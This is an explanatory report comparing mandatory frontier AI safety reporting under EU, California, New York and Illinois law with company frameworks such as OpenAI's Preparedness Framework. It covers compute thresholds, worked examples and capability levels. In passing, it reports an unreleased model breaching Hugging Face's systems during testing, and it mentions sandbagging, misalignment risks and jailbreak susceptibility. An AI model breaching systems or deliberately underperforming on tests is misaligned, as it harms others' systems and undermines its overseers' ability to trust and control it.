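# When Frontier AI Safety Reports Are Mandatory: Company Frameworks and the Laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois

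## What frontier safety reports are and how they became a legal duty

Frontier safety reports are documents in which developers of the most capable AI models state what dangerous things a model can do, what they have done to prevent harm, or what has gone wrong. In 2023 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic began voluntarily adopting written policies that govern this reporting. Since then the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make parts of it compulsory. The company policies remain in place, so a developer that releases a new model may have to satisfy its own policy, EU law and California law at the same time.

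### Frontier models and training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. The report's examples as of March 2025 included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

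"Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, because a company may not know how capable a model is until it has built and tested it. Legislators have therefore relied mainly on training compute: the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform while they adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

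training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights and a token is a word or a piece of one. Of the six operations, two go into running a token through the model and about four into working out how to correct each weight afterwards. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations, which is the line that the US state laws draw. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic. A hundred thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days.

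The abbreviation "FLOPs" causes some confusion. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI policies by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines it as operations per second, which is a measure of a chip's speed. The thresholds in the laws are based on the total number of operations.

Compute is also only a stand-in for capability. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, so by the rule of thumb it would have to train on roughly 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. It almost certainly used far less compute than that, but Bommasani and colleagues counted it as a frontier model. They call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

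### Frameworks, system cards and incident reports

A company framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks that applies to each new model. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists the kinds of ability it is most concerned about, sets levels within each, and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches a level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the two levels as High and Critical. OpenAI first used the Critical level on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, OpenAI must therefore have safeguards in place during development as well as at release.

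A system card is published with a single model and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it chose. In April 2025, OpenAI committed to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1 and several others. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, builds on this practice by allowing a developer to include the required transparency report in its system card.

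An incident report describes an event, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. In California it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and is exempt from the public records law. Anyone can read a company's framework and system cards, but individual incident reports stay with the authorities.

### Coverage, trigger and sanction

People who argue about "mandatory safety reports" often treat three separate questions as one: whether a rule covers the model, what makes a report due, and who can punish a developer that fails to produce one.

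SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework use different triggers. Under SB 53, coverage depends on training compute, and a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new covered model, even if its tests found nothing alarming. Under OpenAI's framework, a finding of High or Critical capability triggers additional safeguards. The Critical rating that OpenAI gave Astra has no counterpart in SB 53, which sets no capability threshold but requires large developers to describe how they define theirs.

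Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty under SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not by itself give any outside body the power to fine the company. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a report therefore faces no fine under that clause.

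### From voluntary policies to SB 53

OpenAI credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with the first proposal for company frameworks, which METR called Responsible Scaling Policies. These are rules that tie further development to safeguards. Anthropic adopted a policy under that name in September 2023. In October, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) reported on the voluntary commitments it had made that July and said it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the document "clearly underspecified" because OpenAI said it was adopting the framework immediately, but the tests in it were only illustrations and the company had not launched its risk scorecard.

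The United States first tried to make reporting compulsory in October 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies developing models with more than 10^26 operations of training compute to report to the federal government, including on the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement. CSIS traces the compute thresholds in the later state bills back to the order's 10^26 figure.

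In May 2024 leading AI developers, 20 by CSIS's count, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks, but there was no penalty for failing to do so. CSIS counts the commitments among the lightest of the nine policies it compared. It thinks this probably reflects weeks of negotiation with the companies before the Seoul summit, and that industry prefers terms that leave it room to decide for itself.

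The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is a general law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Those providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties for such models.

California's first bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went well beyond a duty to report. It would have required developers to have safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. The other contentious parts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, were yearly audits by independent assessors, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and fines tied to the cost of the computing power. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source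 development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

That same month he commissioned the study that became the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published the final report on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no bill. Following the principle of "trust but verify", it recommended that policymakers build on what companies already know and do, require them to publish information about their systems, and set up independent means of checking their claims. It justified the publication duty on the grounds that the industry had no settled norms of transparency and was systematically opaque in key areas.

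Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew heavily on this work. Several of the bill's opening findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word. One names whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency, but omits third-party evaluations, which Bommasani and colleagues had also named. According to CSIS, in July 2025 legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote, leaving only a duty to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

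Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In section 1(l), the California Legislature explained why it made reporting mandatory. It accepted that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public. It concluded that "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required" to give the government and the public timely and accurate information.

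In section 1(l), the Legislature found that reports that differ from company to company are hard to compare, and that some may leave out what the public needs to know. It named no company and cited no example, so the finding is better read as a policy judgement than as evidence, though it agrees with what Bommasani and colleagues had found. Voluntary reporting has another weakness, not mentioned in the finding, which is that a company can change its own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included a public acknowledgement and an assessment that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions were met.

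SB 53 lets companies decide most of their own safety policy but makes that policy legally binding. A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it and comply with it. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If it violates its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A developer that makes few specific commitments therefore has less to breach, a problem the statute only partly addresses by listing topics that every framework must cover.

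### What has followed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum of its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the agreed amendment, which brings the act closer to California's. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Its text, available from the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original article, so comparisons written in 2025, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, are no longer reliable on New York law.

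Illinois followed California and New York when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that they form a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in all three states. The laws are more alike in their vocabulary than in how they check developers' compliance. Illinois requires the outside audit that California dropped, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, finds that parts of the RAISE Act differ markedly from California's law despite the shared definitions.

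Congress has passed no equivalent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order is not a statute and the state laws remain in force. The bill most likely to affect them is the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, although one of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

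The companies have also adjusted their documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. It builds on the company's Preparedness Framework. The latest published version found for this comparison is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

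The table is current as of December 2026. SB 53 does not specify a starting date, so under California's default rule it took effect on the January 1 after it passed.

| Instrument | Legal status | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding EU regulation | In force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; a means of showing compliance with the AI Act | Published July 2025 |
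| California SB 53 | Binding state law | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted state law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted state law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Company policy; rewrite announced | Beta 18 December 2023; version 2 dated 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | Company document written to meet SB 53 and the EU Code | 28 May 2026 |
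| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | First version September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy | First version May 2024 |
| Meta and xAI frameworks | Company policies | First versions 2025 |

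## Which models and companies the laws cover

The EU AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to determine which models they cover. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the three states. The European Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold. California's law gives regulators no such power, but it also uses company revenue to determine whether a developer must provide a short factual report or the full set of documents.

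### From general-purpose model to systemic risk in the EU

A model comes under this part of the AI Act only if it is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still qualifies if it can perform a wide enough range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

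The duties to assess and reduce risks apply only to models with systemic risk. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change this threshold. It still appears on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026.

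The European Commission expects providers to add fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data to the total for the main training run. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

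The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered. A developer outside the EU can avoid the Act's obligations by clearly excluding the EU market. Responsibility then passes to any company that builds the model into a product and offers it there. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless their model has systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

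### Notification, rebuttal and designation

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the test or it becomes known that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. A notification can therefore be due before the model exists. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, since later training may push it above.

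In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the obvious evidence is actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Good safeguards do not help its case, because in the Commission's view a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

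The level that counts as "most advanced" will rise as models improve, so a developer whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP should find the presumption easier to rebut over time. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must conclude, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the types of input and output, according to the copy of the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new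 reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the test, and the provider risks a fine.

### Companies that modify another developer's model

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. In its guidelines, the European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP.

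If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original model's compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company can therefore face a lower threshold if the original developer doesn't disclose the figure than if it does.

A company that crosses the one-third threshold on a model with systemic risk takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The European Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen so large a change when it assessed the risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and most fine-tuning falls well below the threshold. The test is based on the size of a modification, not its purpose, so a brief fine-tuning run that taught a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would not make anyone a new provider under this criterion.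 Later training by the original provider always counts as part of the same model and adds to its total training compute.

### California's compute and revenue tests

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because the definition covers both kinds of arithmetic, a developer cannot avoid the law by switching from one to the other. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks it attempts) or other material modification.

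A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to do so. Because the intention is enough, the law can cover a company from the start of a training run, long before the total passes 10^26 operations.

A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory that belongs to a large corporation can meet this threshold even if its own revenue is small. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the increase among several amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Another of these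 amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

Under the basic duties, every frontier developer must issue a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with the full duties must also have a frontier AI framework, summarize their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

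### A worked example

Take a model with 200 billion parameters that its developer trains on 40 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission accepts this method for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. It also accepts an estimate from the hardware:

training compute = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed it reaches on average. The guidelines put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 20,000 of these chips would need about 56 days to reach 4.8 × 10^25.

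The model's training compute is now almost five times the EU's threshold and less than half of California's. If the developer then uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, which brings the model under SB 53 as well but doesn't change its status in the EU.

The developer's revenue makes no difference to coverage in the EU, but in California it decides how much the developer must report.

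| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First training run only, 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with no more training planned | Presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model, whatever the revenue |
| With reinforcement learning, 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue $300 million | Presumption of systemic risk | Frontier developer: basic duties |
| With reinforcement learning, 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue $600 million | Presumption of systemic risk | Large frontier developer: full duties |
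| A second company does the reinforcement learning on an open model | Second company becomes provider of a model with systemic risk | Unclear |

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that grows from $300 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027 has only the basic duties throughout 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

Models with the same number of parameters can also take very different amounts of compute to train. Many recent language models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 200-billion-parameter model used 20 billion for each token, the first training run would take about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below even the EU's threshold.

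Estimation error also matters when a model is near a threshold. The Commission allows a 30 per cent tolerance, so the true figure behind an estimate of 1.08 × 10^26 could be anywhere between about 7.6 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the EU's threshold, but it extends to both sides of California's. SB 53 sets no tolerance or estimation method, so the developer would have to decide for itself whether the law applied.

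### When the open model belongs to someone else

Suppose one company releases the 4.8 × 10^25 model with open weights, and an unrelated company downloads it and does the reinforcement learning. In the EU, the second company fairly clearly becomes the provider of the modified model and must notify the Commission, because it has used 6 × 10^25, which is more than a third of the original compute (1.6 × 10^25).

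Read literally, California's law makes the modified model a frontier model but leaves it without a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It does not require the same company to have done both, so the total is 1.08 × 10^26 operations and the model qualifies. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification, and neither company has used 10^26 operations of its own.

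One way to close the gap is to count the original training run as the second company's own, arguing that the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model. But a start-up that spent almost nothing fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then become a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the fine-tuned model.

Elsewhere in the statute, the Legislature directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours covering the start-up, but it also found that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which favours leaving it out. The narrower reading seems better because "has used" more naturally describes a company's own computing, but the text does not settle the question.

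### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois set the threshold for a frontier model at the same 10^26 operations, according to a law firm's summary of the Illinois act on Mondaq. Illinois also copied California's $500 million threshold for distinguishing large frontier developers from others. Its main addition is a yearly outside audit, which gives large developers more to do but doesn't extend the law to more models. The firm interprets all three laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

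The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models is 10^23. The same summary mistakenly gives 10^25 as the threshold for all general-purpose models. CSIS describes the difference correctly and concludes that the EU regime covers more models than any current state law, partly because the Commission can designate smaller ones.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

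The main argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training begins by adding up the computation they plan to use. The European Commission adds that training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". This matters less if the threshold only determines who has to assess the risks. Under SB 53, large frontier developers then apply their own capability thresholds.

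Better training methods weaken the link between compute and capability. If a new technique halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations takes 8 × 10^25 and falls below the 10^26 threshold in California's law, even though it is just as capable. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) warn of this in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* and cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what the threshold misses. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below 10^26, yet the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those tests are evidence of weak safeguards, but they do not show that DeepSeek had matched the most capable models with less compute, which the efficiency argument would require.

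Distillation is harder to cover with the thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated privately by a parent model with one trillion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 2.6 × 10^24, well below the 10^25 threshold, because the parent's training compute does not count, even if it exceeded 10^26. The small model may still have acquired many of the parent's capabilities. SB 53 does not mention distillation or synthetic data.

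The thresholds also exclude inference, the computation a model uses to answer. Many models do better on hard problems when they can reason at length or make many attempts. Running the 200-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning takes 4 × 10^17. A company could allow a hundred times as much computation for each problem, and sell a noticeably stronger product, without adding to the training total. The EU counts inference only when its output is used in training, as private synthetic data is.

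Even where compute is a good guide, outsiders often cannot check it. Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, and there are no reliable public figures for the leading closed models of 2026. To use the Commission's formulas, outsiders would need either the number of parameters and tokens or the number of chips and how long they ran. SB 53 requires a transparency report to state a model's languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that calculates its model's compute as below 10^26 does not have to publish anything, and the public cannot tell whether it counted correctly.

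The EU is better placed because the Commission receives the estimate with each notification. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secret protection. The list shows outsiders which models the Commission treats as having systemic risk, but it will not reveal a model whose provider failed to give a required notification.

### Regulating the company instead

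A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on the developer. They might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development, or on compute. Rules for particular models and uses would remain but play a smaller role. This approach would deal with much of the distillation problem, because a leading company's small models would fall under the same rules as its largest, and nobody would have to count the operations used to train each one.

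SB 53's revenue test misses some companies, because a company can build very capable models before it sells much. A well-funded laboratory that trains a model with 10^26 operations before it has any customers has only the basic duties. A test based on spending would cover that laboratory but, like a compute threshold, would miss a company that found a much cheaper way to train a capable model.

California has not settled which companies to cover either. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count this choice among the early decisions in carrying out SB 53 that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

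### How many models will cross the lines

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The law firm's summary on Mondaq, written after Illinois passed its law in July 2026, still puts the number at a handful. It cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the number nearly doubling each year. The summary attributes this projection to unnamed analysts and gives no method, so the figures are best treated as a rough indication of growth.

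Any model above 10^26 is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so at least as many models will exceed the EU's threshold. If the projection is roughly right, most models over the American threshold in 2030 will not be among the most capable at that time. California's revenue test would still exempt smaller developers from the full duties. In the EU, such a developer would have to rebut the presumption for its model or persuade the Commission to raise the threshold.

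### How each law can change its threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which amends details of an EU law without reopening the whole law. Article 51, as published by the Commission, requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, and calls for capability benchmarks to supplement it. The figures of 10^23 and one-third are easier to change because they appear only in the Commission's guidelines.

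The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. It is not obvious whether a review should raise or lower the threshold. Capable models need less compute than before because training is more efficient, which is a reason to lower it, but a growing number of models exceed it, which favours raising it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced.

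Only the Legislature can change California's definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and must address the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

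The California Legislature requires the department to consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. Developers can readily tell in advance whether they will meet the present compute threshold, but this is hard for outsiders to verify.

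The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026, but its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page had no draft recommendations in May. In the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no report filed as of August.

*From Veto to Victory*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, presents the yearly review as the flexibility recommended in the draft California Report, which called for thresholds that legislators could readily update. This overstates the flexibility, because the department can only advise. Even if it recommends a new threshold by January and the Legislature agrees during 2027, an ordinary bill would by default take effect on 1 January 2028. A change in California would also not alter the 10^26 figure in New York's and Illinois's laws.

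## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties reports to capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets requirements based on what a model can do, whereas the EU and the US states decide which models to regulate mainly by training compute. OpenAI tests its frontier models for a short list of dangerous abilities, and the level of ability it finds determines which safeguards the model needs and some of what the company publishes about it.

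### The version in force

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was still the latest published version at the start of December 2026. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. The basic design does date from then, but version 2 changed a good deal. For example, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its decisions.

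When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, its post still linked to version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. The company has added newer requirements in separate posts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The definitions of High and Critical therefore come from version 2, but some of the safeguards OpenAI now applies appear only in the posts.

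### Which systems and risks it covers

A new release, or a change to an existing one, comes under the framework if there is a "plausible chance" that the system will reach High or Critical and no earlier Safeguards Report deals with the risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones used only inside the company
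- existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because OpenAI releases the weights
- updated or distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

The framework has no compute threshold, so it can cover a small distilled model that falls outside SB 53. But its test is less predictable than a compute count, because it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether there is a "plausible chance".

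OpenAI makes a risk a Tracked Category, which it tests for at each covered deployment, if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
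- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

OpenAI sets a much higher bar for severity than SB 53, under which a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could count under the statute but would fall well below OpenAI's threshold.

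Risks that OpenAI does not yet know how to measure do not meet the second criterion. OpenAI places some of them in Research Categories, for which it works on threat models and tests but sets no High or Critical level. These categories include autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

### High and Critical in the three Tracked Categories

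OpenAI defines High and Critical capabilities separately for each category. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical capability creates a new route "with no ready precedent". The cybersecurity definitions refer to zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
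|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | "[R]emoves existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Without human intervention, develops zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
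| AI self-improvement | Has an impact like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Is "capable of recursively self improving", meaning fully automated AI research and development |

A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent. It also reaches that level if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is taking four weeks to make a jump like the one from its o1 model to o3, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

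The safeguards for a High rating also differ by category. All three categories require security controls that protect the model from theft and tampering. Biology and cybersecurity also require safeguards against misuse before external release. Only cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting against its developer's intentions), and these apply to large-scale use inside the company. For all three categories, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

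The timing differs because different actors could cause the harm. At High, the main danger is a malicious user, who cannot reach an unreleased model without stealing it, so OpenAI can secure the model during development and finish the misuse safeguards before release. At Critical, an insider or the model itself might do severe damage without any release. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a model with Critical cyber capability. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, which shows that delaying a launch does not remove this danger.

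### From evaluation to a decision

OpenAI begins with automated tests called Scalable Evaluations, which have preset pass marks ("indicative thresholds"). To estimate the most an attacker could get out of the model, it tests a version that seldom refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model.

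The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how it turns scores into a rating. Four tests cover the practical laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack. OpenAI based these three pass marks on the performance of human experts:

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
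| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

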